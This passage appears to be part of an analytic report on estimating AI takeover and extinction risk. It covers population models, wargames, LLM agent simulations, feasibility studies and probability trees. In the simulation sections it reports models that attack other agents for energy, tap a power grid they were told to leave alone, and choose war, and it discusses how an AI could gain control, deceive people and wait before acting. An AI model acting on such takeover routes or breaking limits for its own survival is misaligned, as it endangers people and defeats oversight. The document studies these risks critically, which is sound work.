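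The other 97.6 percent of cases do not necessarily end in human extinction, because the sweep assumes that AI cannot restore itself, and the proof that too little alignment leads to extinction does not cover AI of that kind. Lo and Zhao also warn that the ranges are illustrative and that the percentages are not probabilities of real outcomes. Nobody has the record of failures that the model needs. The jump from 2.4 to 99.7 percent shows how little we can learn from the model about the real world until someone measures these inputs.

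### How long selection takes

Lo and Zhao assume for most of their results that AI behaviour adjusts immediately to whatever selection favours, but they also calculated how long the adjustment would take. In simulations that began after human control had ended, with 50 AI cycles per human generation, AI behaviour typically took 600 to 2,200 cycles to get close to its final mix. This is 12 to 45 human generations, or at least 300 years.

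Selection is much faster where alignment brings only disadvantages. If helping puts instances at a 5 percent disadvantage and people restore instances however they behave, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances falls by about 92 percent within one human generation. This rapid decline matters far more than the final mix for an estimate that runs to 2050.

### Whether AI systems can evolve if companies design them

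Critics may doubt that ecological equations apply to AI at all because, unlike animals, AI systems are designed by companies that decide how many copies to run and can retrain every copy of a model at once.

Chakraborty answers that the comparison concerns the structure of the relationship, so AI need not literally be another species. On this account, coexistence is more likely to last if both sides gain, neither can push all its burdens onto the other, and each can punish the other or leave. Lo and Zhao reply that selection does not require a wish to reproduce. Models spread when companies deploy them, differ because of their training, and compete for computing power. Those whose behaviour leads to more copies become more common, and designers decide how faithfully a new model inherits the old one's behaviour.

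These replies are correct but limited. Population equations can also describe nonliving things. Affili and colleagues suggest that their equations could represent two computer companies that grow by reinvesting their profits, one of which spreads a virus to damage the other's operating system. Things that are designed can also undergo selection. Breeders choose which dogs have puppies, and selecting for flat faces has produced breeds that struggle to breathe.

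Some selection takes place, but it may not work as it does in Lo and Zhao's model. In the model, selection acts only on types that already exist, whereas a developer can introduce a new type overnight or withdraw one that is spreading. Lo and Zhao list selection by AI companies among the things their model leaves out. Today, the types that spread are mostly those that customers and investors pay for. This payment is closer to a reward in normal times than to repairs after a failure, and Lo and Zhao find that such rewards can favour full alignment if the people paying can recognise it.

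The same problem affects the simple competition model. AI's carrying capacity rose from 100 to 300 in the example because somebody built power stations and chip factories for it. If people still controlled construction, they could stop at 150. The competition equations therefore apply mainly to a future in which people no longer decide how many AI systems run, or in which rivalry between companies and countries keeps anyone from stopping construction. An analyst who uses the results in a forecast has to multiply them by the probability of such a future.

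## Exercises with human players and with language models

Tabletop exercises include decision-making, which population models leave out. People play governments or companies and respond to a crisis as it unfolds. Researchers have also begun to use language models as players, which makes it easy to run hundreds of games. Both methods show how players behave in a given situation, but not how likely the situation is.

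### How a tabletop exercise works

The organisers write a starting scenario, give each player or team a role and divide the story into turns. In each turn the players receive news, discuss it and choose their actions. Someone then decides the results, a step wargamers call adjudication. Suppose a team tries to cut the power to a data centre running hostile AI systems. Under rigid adjudication, the facilitator follows a rulebook, which might require a roll of 11 or more on a 20-sided die for the attempt to succeed. Under semi-rigid adjudication, the facilitator starts from the rulebook but might raise the required roll to 14 because the site has its own generators. Under free adjudication, the facilitator relies on judgement alone.

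Notetakers record what the players decided and why, where they disagreed, and what information or equipment they wished they had. These notes are often more useful than the ending, because a different facilitator's rulings might have changed how the exercise ended.

In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how much AI judges' rulings vary by having them rule repeatedly on 378 actions from nine scripted games, with the dice rolls held fixed. When a judge could only adjust the rulebook's target, ruling again changed 3 to 6 percent of the outcomes. When the judge set the target on its own, ruling again changed 14 to 16 percent. If, for example, a game's ending depended on five independent rulings, each with a 15 percent chance of coming out differently, there would be a 56 percent chance that at least one of them would. Human facilitators may be more or less consistent than Epstein's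 AI judges.

### Races to build advanced AI

Intelligence Rising is a game about a race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 players.

Two teams play states, normally the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn covers two years. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, such as a treaty or a cyberattack, and divides its research effort among technologies. Teams make these choices without seeing what the others have chosen that turn, and they can keep their own choices secret afterwards. The facilitator then works out all the results at the same time, using the teams' military, cyber and political strength, dice, and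 a good deal of judgement.

Chips were often the contested resource. In around a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan and took over its chip factories. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing first, and in a few, players used nuclear weapons. The attacks on the leader follow the logic of preventive war, but they were between states and happened before any AI system had goals of its own.

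In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option of waiting because of safety concerns. No team chose to wait, although many players knew about AI risk and cared about it. Players sometimes paused development earlier, and those games tended to end better. The few agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly often failed because someone secretly broke them.

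Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their evidence. The three facilitators also helped design the game and wrote the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the analysis rests on memory, and the paper describes most patterns with words like "often" instead of counts. They deliberately made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality. Some American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. Most players were European or American, so the finding that China took safety at least as seriously as the United States mostly reflects how Western players imagine China.

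### A cyberattack by AI agents

RAND, a US research organisation, runs shorter exercises called Day After AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. The participants play senior US officials advising the president, and the facilitator plays the national security adviser. Each run takes two hours and has two turns.

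In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, in the second turn, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and their goals are unknown.

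| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior US officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| **Total** | **14** | **13** | **12** | **11** |

The players' decisions depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, so every group looked for steps that made sense either way, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

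In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the AI agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree on whether civilians should smash machines that might be infected. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far.

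The exercise ends there. Nobody rules on whether the counterattack works, so no run ends in human dominance, AI dominance or any other listed outcome. Smith and colleagues also changed the scenario slightly between runs, and the groups were very different, from mostly junior analysts in the third run to only current and former government officials in the fourth. They describe the results as an initial view and plan further runs in which players have better tools, such as a way to trace an attack quickly. Girven, another RAND author, says the aim of the series is preparedness rather than prediction.

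### Language models short of energy

When language models are the players, researchers can repeat a game exactly and change one thing at a time. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) adapts Sugarscape, a 1996 model in which simple agents compete for food on a grid, by having a language model control each agent. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, gains 50 when it finds food, and dies if it runs out. Agents can also give energy to a neighbour, or kill the neighbour and take its energy. The prompt includes these rules but no instruction to survive.

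In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. Masumori and Ikegami then repeated the test with one sentence added to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game." The table shows the percentage of trials with an attack or a gift of energy.

| Model | Attacks | Attacks with "game" sentence | Gifts | Gifts with "game" sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
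| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 16.7 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83.3 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |

Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's attacks as a sign of a genuine survival instinct, because the attacks became rarer when the model was told it was playing a game. But GPT-4o may have just continued the story the prompt suggested, and killing is more likely in a story about starvation than in a game. Masumori and Ikegami also write that larger models are more aggressive, but their figures don't support this, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

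The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, and the reported spread also fits six trials per model and prompt. GPT-4o's attacks therefore fell from five of six trials to one. If the extra sentence had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 8 percent of the time.

In another test, the agents had to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it crossed poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time. The prompt warned that an agent stepping on the poison would "die soon", so some agents may have turned back because the task seemed hopeless.

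The agents in these tests attacked only each other. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) added people who could be harmed. In each run, four copies of one model each need a unit of power per turn for 13 turns. They can draw on a shared battery or tap a power grid, which they are told not to do because the grid supplies hospitals and homes. In 570 runs across 11 models, some models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, almost never tapped the grid, while others tapped it up to 36 times in a run, even when they had plenty of power. Scarcity substantially increased violations in nearly half of the models.

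In the scarcest setting, all four agents could have survived by taking 2.5 units each from the battery. They rarely gave each other power, and only half of the agents that behaved ethically survived.

Language models sometimes share scarce resources. In *The Energy Society* (2026), each agent has a limited budget that shrinks with every piece of text it produces, and the agent stops working when the budget runs out. When the researchers changed the setting from competitive to cooperative, agents began donating from their budgets to revive others, and sometimes shut themselves down by doing so.

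### Attack or do nothing

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a much simpler game. In each period, two agents choose between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ends the game. The prompt ranks the results in the same order as Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma, with attacking a peaceful opponent ranked best. A game with no attack stops after ten periods, but the agents do not know this.

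Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time. One version had three agents, another told the agents that there would be exactly ten periods, and a third let them send nonbinding public messages. Each of four models played each version 20 times, making 320 games. The table shows the percentage that ended in war.

| Model | Basic game | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
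| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| **All four** | **65** | **81.3** | **100** | **42.5** |

Compared with the basic game, adding a third agent raised the war rate by 16.3 percentage points (standard error 4.7). A known end to the game raised it by 35 points (standard error 4.5), and messages lowered it by 22.5 points (standard error 5.8). The true figure usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

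A third agent raises the war rate partly because one more agent can start the war. If the agents attacked independently, and each model attacked as often as it did in the basic game, the overall war rate would rise to about 71 percent. The actual rate was about 10 points higher, which suggests that a third agent also made the models more willing to attack. Most of that difference comes from Claude Sonnet, which had never attacked in the basic game.

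Knowing when the game would end had the largest effect. In the tenth period there is no future peace to protect, so attacking is the better choice. Each agent can foresee this, which leaves no reason to hold back in the ninth period, and so on back to the first. In 60 of the 80 games, war broke out immediately. Salib and Goldstein hope that repeated trade will keep the peace, but this could fail for the same reason if both sides knew when the last trade would take place.

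The effect of messages is harder to explain. Agents could read each other's messages only from the second period on, but 33 of the 34 wars in the version with messages began in the first period, as did 51 of the 52 wars in the basic game. Almost all of the drop in wars therefore came before any agent had read a message. The prospect of talking, or the wording that announced it, seems to have made the models more peaceful.

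### What exercises and simulations are good for

Exercises can turn up moves and problems an analyst has overlooked. One of RAND's four groups realised that the AI agents would probably have compromised the communications network that everyone needed to organise a response. In one of Chupilkin's games, a GPT-5 agent proposed that each side announce any attack one period in advance, so that neither had to fear a surprise. An idea like this can be worth studying even if it comes up only once.

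Exercises can also test assumptions about behaviour. A single attack by GPT-4o is enough to refute the assumption that a language model would never kill for resources unless told to, and Claude Sonnet's 20 peaceful games refute the assumption that a model in a prisoner's dilemma will always attack. But these results are little evidence of how newer models would behave, and the models in the same study differed too much to support claims about how "AI" behaves in general.

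Simulations with language models are best at comparing conditions. Any oddity in Chupilkin's prompt is present in all four versions, so the differences between them are more trustworthy than the war rate in any one. But such comparisons may not carry over to other games. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of messages in Chicken, a game in which each side wants the other to give way but both do worst if neither does. With messages, mutual crashes rose from 6 to 26 percent, because models that expected the other side to swerve often drove straight on.

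### Why the share of bad endings is not a probability

As with any simulation, the share of games that end in AI dominance applies only to the scenario and rules used. The people who design the games determine much of that result before play begins.

The designers of an exercise choose its scenario. RAND wrote rogue AI agents into the second turn of Robot Insurgency, so they appear in every run. If every group failed to stop them, that would be some evidence about the response to such an attack, but not about the chance that one will occur.

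The rules and the facilitator then shape the ending. In Intelligence Rising, each team that deploys the most advanced AI rolls dice to find out whether it is safe, and one unsafe system is enough to make the game end badly. Suppose a system is unsafe on a roll of 1 to 8 on a 20-sided die. The chance of a bad ending is then 40 percent if one team deploys and 64 percent if two do. The players influence how many teams deploy and how much safety work they do first, but the designers' guess about how hard it is to make AI safe determines much of the result.

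The way a prompt presents a situation also affects what language models choose. Cobben and colleagues gave 15 models 1,535 high-stakes situations, such as a choice between limiting autonomous weapons and building them faster. The models missed the best result for both sides combined in 39 percent of cases. In the prisoner's dilemmas, both sides cooperated 47 percent of the time when the models read a realistic story, but the models made the selfish choice about 91 percent of the time when they saw only the payoffs.

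Chupilkin's game has no story either, so a more realistic version might well produce fewer wars. Realism may also reduce escalation in exercises with people. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a hypothesis that abstract, computer-assisted wargames escalate more easily because they hide the human suffering that fighting causes.

Even with a fixed prompt, the overall rate depends on which models take part. Chupilkin's 65 percent is the equally weighted average of four models' rates. Claude Sonnet's rate was zero, and the other three models averaged 86.7 percent. Nobody knows which mixture of models would best represent the AI systems in a future conflict.

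Models might also behave differently if they realise they are being tested. Cobben and colleagues had another AI search the written reasoning of ten models for signs of this realisation and found them in only 0.34 percent of cases on average. That is reassuring, although a model can realise it is being tested without writing that down.

### How much four runs can show

Even if the scenario, rules and players were perfectly realistic, a few runs would leave a wide range of possible rates. Suppose an outcome has a chance *q* of occurring in each run and the runs are independent. The chance that it never occurs in four runs is (1 − *q*)⁴. If *q* is 30 percent, that is 0.7⁴, or 24 percent, so four runs without the outcome would be no surprise. The usual 95 percent upper limit is the value of *q* at which the chance of seeing no cases falls to 5 percent:

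(1 − *q*)⁴ = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53.

An outcome that never occurs in four runs could therefore still have a rate of up to about 53 percent. The formula also works for other numbers of runs, with that number in place of the 4.

| Independent runs without the outcome | Highest rate still compatible at the 95% level |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 43 | 7% |
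| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

All four RAND groups wanted to attack the rogue AI agents, but by the same calculation, the share of similar groups that would want to could be as low as 47 percent. Five models never attacked under Masumori and Ikegami's standard prompt, but if each had six trials, its true attack rate could be as high as 39 percent. Claude Sonnet's war rate could be as high as 14 percent, even though all 20 of its games were peaceful.

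No team waited in any of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising. If waiting was an option in all of them, the upper limit on the share of games in which a team waits would be about 7 percent. But the games were not independent. The same three people ran them and exchanged lessons along the way, and the players often came from the same circles. If the facilitators made waiting look unattractive, they could have done so in every game. The true limit is therefore higher, by an unknown amount.

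RAND has also published results from other exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants about an AI-designed virus, and *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of simulations in all. An analyst can't simply add these together, because an exercise about a pandemic is not another trial of how a group responds to rogue AI. The 119 participants don't count as 119 trials either, because people in a group influence each other and decide together.

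With language models, the number of runs is rarely the main problem. Anyone with a modest budget could run Chupilkin's basic game 10,000 times and estimate the war rate for that prompt and those models to within about one percentage point, but adding a single sentence to the prompt could change the rate by far more than that.

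## Checking whether an outcome is physically possible

Simulations and exercises start from a situation and run forward to whatever ending the rules and players produce. An analyst can also work backwards: choose an ending, list what it would require, and check each requirement against what we know about engineering, biology and geography. The result doesn't depend on how a prompt is worded, but it can change if the list omits a requirement.

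Suppose the outcome is that AI systems control 90 percent of a country's electricity and people cannot take it back. For this to happen, AI systems must have seized power stations, or someone must have built new ones for them. People or machines must deliver fuel and replace broken parts. The people who could cut the power lines must be unwilling, afraid or unable to do so. If any of these conditions cannot be met, the outcome cannot happen this way, though it might happen another way.

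Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, split the route to extinction into five steps: an AI failure or misuse has serious effects, the effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and recovery fails. Each step needs its own evidence, so proof that AI could cause a disaster is not enough to prove that it could cause extinction. The route to permanent disempowerment is shorter and may not include a disaster. People hand over important decisions, gradually lose their influence, and then lose any realistic way of getting it back. A safeguard against one outcome, such as a store of food for survivors, may be useless against the other.

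Extinction is the hardest outcome to bring about. According to the review article *Extinction of the human species*, to cause extinction a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to understand the threat or fail to respond in time.

### RAND's extinction study

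RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies this method. The team asked whether an AI could kill every human if it tried, but did not assess whether it would try. They did not count a collapse with survivors as extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. A single convincing scenario would refute this, so they looked for one involving nuclear war, pandemics or deliberate heating of the climate.

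RAND found no plausible way for nuclear war to cause extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the explosions could not reach everyone and the fallout could not cover all farmland. However, Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reported in October 2026 that the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health gives nuclear war "extinction potential" and warns of a famine that would affect every region. A famine can affect every region and still leave survivors, so that warning alone does not refute RAND's result.

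The team found a pandemic harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. If 5,000 were enough, a catastrophe would have to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million to cause extinction. An AI would also have to reach the many communities that would isolate themselves. The team could not tell whether a pandemic was a likely extinction risk, but did not rule it out.

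The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Gases with a much stronger warming effect than carbon dioxide could in principle make the Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025), but the researchers were unsure what AI would contribute. Any attacker would need to run a huge industrial operation and hide it from international monitoring.

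Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard for an AI to bring about, but not impossible. The claim that it is possible is better supported than the claim that it is very hard, because one workable route is enough to show possibility, whereas the difficulty of three routes is little evidence that a fourth would be difficult too. Vermeer and his RAND colleagues also accept that an attacker might combine methods, in which case no single method would have to kill everyone.

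### Four requirements and their warning signs

In all three scenarios, the RAND team found that an AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

An AI that lacked any of these would fail, so the list can also serve as a set of indicators. The report's finding on nuclear weapons holds only "at present", because it depends on strict safeguards in the command systems. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), the report warns that this could change if governments bring AI into the chain of nuclear decisions, or if AI gains unauthorised access to the systems. On the third requirement, Vermeer notes that developers have already seen AI with some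 capacity for scheming and deception. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) instead derives three of its indicators from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems.

The first requirement is the most doubtful. Vermeer says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, although developers might accidentally build an AI with all four capabilities. That may be true of the three scenarios, since each takes long, deliberate effort. But it does not cover an AI that changes the air or temperature for its own industrial purposes, which is what worries Critch and Krueger.

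### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that RAND should have first studied how an AI could take control, because conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the population. An AI could take control in a similar way, or manipulate people into not resisting. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The Observatory also sees no reason why a future AI would limit itself to the three kinds of attack RAND examined.

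The point about time is strong because much of the difficulty RAND found comes from survivors who hide or isolate themselves during the attack. An AI that already governed people could disarm them before attacking and would have no deadline.

The Dutch example is weaker because it leaves out the soldiers who died fighting before the surrender, and because the occupation ended after five years, since other countries fought on. To dominate humanity permanently, an AI would have to defeat or deter everyone who might come to the victims' aid. The Observatory also does not explain how an AI would get into a position to demand surrender.

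One commenter objected that the reply unfairly changed the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of killing everyone. This is a fair defence of the study, because Vermeer is open about the narrow question and a narrow question is easier to answer. But it is not a good defence of Vermeer's advice that people should not give up the benefits of AI to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe". That advice also depends on how likely people are to lose control without dying out, which the study did not try to estimate.

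### Losing land and energy without an attack

People might also die without an AI attacking them. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt lists industrial expansion among the main reasons people might die after a takeover. AI systems could keep building until too little was left for people to live on.

Data centres use about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, so their consumption would have to double about six times to match what the whole world uses today. The International Energy Agency projects growth to 2030 of roughly one doubling every five years, and at that rate six doublings would take about 30 years. If AI systems ran their own factories and doubled their consumption every year, it would take about six years. People could survive this growth if the extra electricity came from new power stations in deserts, but not if the power stations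 and factories took over most farmland.

Even if such an expansion would eventually run out of resources, people would be in danger long before AI systems had used up the planet. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps disagreements about AI risk, records an argument from some optimists that the Earth lacks the energy and materials for a runaway AI, and that a system that destroys its surroundings destroys itself.

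*John Clark Levin's Shortform* raises the better objection that people would fight back. They would die passively only if the AI systems had disempowered them completely and almost instantly. Levin therefore expects a conflict to end with either relatively few deaths or extinction, and seldom with anything in between. If he is right, gradual displacement would probably turn into open conflict, and the outcome would then depend largely on whether the AI side could win while people still ran its power stations.

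### What AI systems still need people for

An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working. AI Impacts, a research group, wrote in an early version of this argument that "Murdering all humans is suicide" for an AI that relies on a power grid run by humans. Lo and Zhao reach a similar result for AI populations that depend entirely on people for repairs.

This is partly an argument about motive, so it fails if an AI doesn't care whether it survives or misjudges how much it needs people. RAND's version avoids this problem because it is about ability. In the pandemic scenario, an AI would still have to reach isolated survivors after most people had died, but by then its infrastructure "would almost certainly shut down", so even an AI that was willing to die would stop before it had killed everyone.

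In a conflict over resources, four physical dependencies matter most:

- **Power plants and grids.** A data centre stops when its power and backup supplies run out, so this dependence has the quickest effect. It is also slow to escape. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) points out that grids, substations and cooling systems take much longer to expand than computing capacity.
- **Chip factories.** Chips already in use can keep running for years, so losing the factories would first limit growth. But replacements would be hard to find. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), the most advanced chips depend on lithography machines from one company, ASML, on factories run largely by another, TSMC, and on a few makers of high-bandwidth memory.
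- **Maintenance.** People repair cables, clear faults and keep mines open in thousands of different places.
- **Robots.** These matter because they could end the other three dependencies.

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robotics for years. They disagree about when AI will be self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves if every human died. To do that, the systems would have to run everything from quartz mines to chip factories. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

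Part of the disagreement is about whether robots are limited more by their AI or by their hardware. Cotra thinks the AI is the bigger problem, and it is improving quickly. Lee points to the advantages of human bodies, which have hands full of touch sensors, heal themselves, and last for decades. A robot that needs a new elbow motor every week would be of little use in a remote mine. Six years ago, Lee saw small delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere, but they still haven't.

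Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and expects future systems to work out the rest by trial and error.

The number of robots is easier to calculate. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year, output doubles annually, and AI systems need 20 million robots to replace people. If the robots never wore out, there would be enough after 11 years. If each lasted only a week, it would take about 18 years. If output doubled only every two years, it would take about 20 years even if the robots never wore out. Cotra and Lee would therefore watch how many humanoid robots companies make and how capable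 the robots are, and Lee would pay particular attention to their cost and ease of repair.

### What an AI can do while it depends on people

An AI that depends on people cannot kill everyone and keep running. But Cotra argued in January 2026, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, that AI systems might take over the world and keep control while people still did essential physical work. Lee can imagine an AI running a society through people who wear cameras and follow instructions from an earpiece. He thinks this could become possible a decade or more before AI becomes fully self-sufficient, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way.

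Workers who run a grid have real power because they could refuse to work and switch it off. But, as in Thompson's model of theft, a threat to do so is less believable if people would suffer from the shutdown too.

An AI's dependence on people also doesn't protect everyone equally. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. Forty million, for example, would be about 0.5 percent of humanity. Those workers need farmers, doctors and teachers, so the AI would have reason to keep many more people alive, but perhaps not all eight billion. Cotra worries most about the point where a few thousand people are enough, because an AI might then need only a small group that it had coerced or won over.

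People could prolong AI's dependence on humans by keeping human workers in power plants and chip factories. Even an AI clever enough to run everything would struggle if nobody had built the robots it needed. But Cotra expects companies to automate their own industry within a couple of years of being able to.

An AI that foresees this has a good reason to cooperate for now and wait, while people who foresee it have a reason to act early, as in the bargaining model of preventive war.

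### Changing the numbers

A feasibility check should change only the probabilities that depend on the step it examined. In the illustrative table of the five outcomes, AI dominance had a 12 percent chance, and extinction had a 25 percent chance if AI dominance occurred. Suppose the estimate runs to 2050, and the analyst concludes from RAND's findings that an AI would have great difficulty killing everyone by then. She might lower the 25 percent to 5 percent. The contribution from AI dominance to the total chance of extinction would then fall from 3.0 to 0.6 percentage points, and the total would fall from 4.1 to 1.7 percent. AI dominance would stay at 12 percent and loss of control at 10 percent, because RAND did not test either.

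The same reduction would be much harder to defend in an estimate that covers several centuries. By the end of that period, AI systems might no longer need people, and an AI in control would have had all the time it needed.

If an AI must be self-sufficient to finish killing everyone, the chance that it deliberately does so by a given date cannot be higher than the chance that it is self-sufficient by then. Lee's figures put this upper limit below 10 percent for the next 20 years, before the analyst considers whether an AI would want to kill everyone. Cotra's put it above 50 percent for the next ten years, which is too high to rule out much. Neither limit applies to an accident that keeps killing people after the machines have stopped.

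## Turning scenarios into probabilities

A feasibility check can rule out an outcome or limit its probability, but most outcomes pass, and the analyst still has to estimate how likely each one is. Analysts commonly do this in four ways: they multiply the chances of successive steps, ask experts, run a model many times with random inputs, or estimate a yearly risk and add it up over time.

### A tree of conditional probabilities

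Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 40 percent chance that AI systems with conflicting goals will be able to contest resources with humans by 2050, and a 30 percent chance that no bargain holds if they can. The chance of war is then 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 percent. Suppose also that half of such wars end in AI dominance, 30 percent in human dominance and 20 percent in mutual destruction, and that humans lose control in 15 percent of the cases without a war.

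| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI dominance after a war | 0.12 × 0.50 | 6.0% |
| Human dominance after a war | 0.12 × 0.30 | 3.6% |
| Mutual destruction | 0.12 × 0.20 | 2.4% |
| Loss of control without a war | 0.88 × 0.15 | 13.2% |
| Coexistence or human dominance without a war | 0.88 × 0.85 | 74.8% |

Loss of control without a war is more likely here than the three war outcomes together, because its 15 percent chance applies to the 88 percent of cases with no war. Studying only how a war would end therefore leaves out the larger part of the problem.

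Every number after the first must be conditional on the steps before it. The 30 percent is the chance that bargaining fails if there is something to bargain over. The overall chance of a failed bargain is 12 percent, and multiplying that by 0.4 would count the first step twice and give 4.8 percent.

Errors in the inputs also multiply. If the first two inputs are really 80 and 60 percent, the chance of war is 48 percent, four times the original estimate, and the chance of a war followed by AI dominance rises from 6 to 24 percent. The chance of losing control without a war drops to 7.8 percent because avoiding war is less likely. If six inputs were multiplied and each was half its true value, the result would be too low by a factor of 64.

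Anything the analyst leaves out of the tree gets a probability of zero. This tree has no branch for AI becoming dominant without a war, though that could happen through a long series of small concessions. If 5 percent of the cases without a war ended that way, the probability of AI dominance would rise from 6 to 10.4 percent.

### Different trees with similar totals

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a tree with four questions. (People use "p(doom)" for an estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similar disaster.) Will AI that does every economically valuable task better than people arrive within the chosen period (*p*₁)? If so, will it take over the most important decisions (*p*₂)? If it takes over, will its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (*p*₃)? If they don't, will it resist correction when its goals later turn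 out to be wrong (*p*₄)? Two branches end in catastrophe:

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

If every answer is 50 percent, this gives 12.5 + 6.25, or about 19 percent. The total depends on the number of questions, even though answering 50 percent to everything may feel neutral. For example, six steps that must all happen would give 1.6 percent.

Very different views can produce nearly the same total, as three of the paper's illustrative cases show.

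| *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, *p*₄ | No takeover | Takeover that goes well | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 75% | 6% | 19% |
| 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 70% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 20% | 65% | 15% |

Someone with the view in the last row expects AI to take over and the outcome to be good. In the first row, AI probably never takes over, but a takeover would be catastrophic three times out of four. Most of these takeovers would count as AI dominance, even the ones that go well, so the probability of AI dominance is up to 25 percent in the first row and up to 80 percent in the last.

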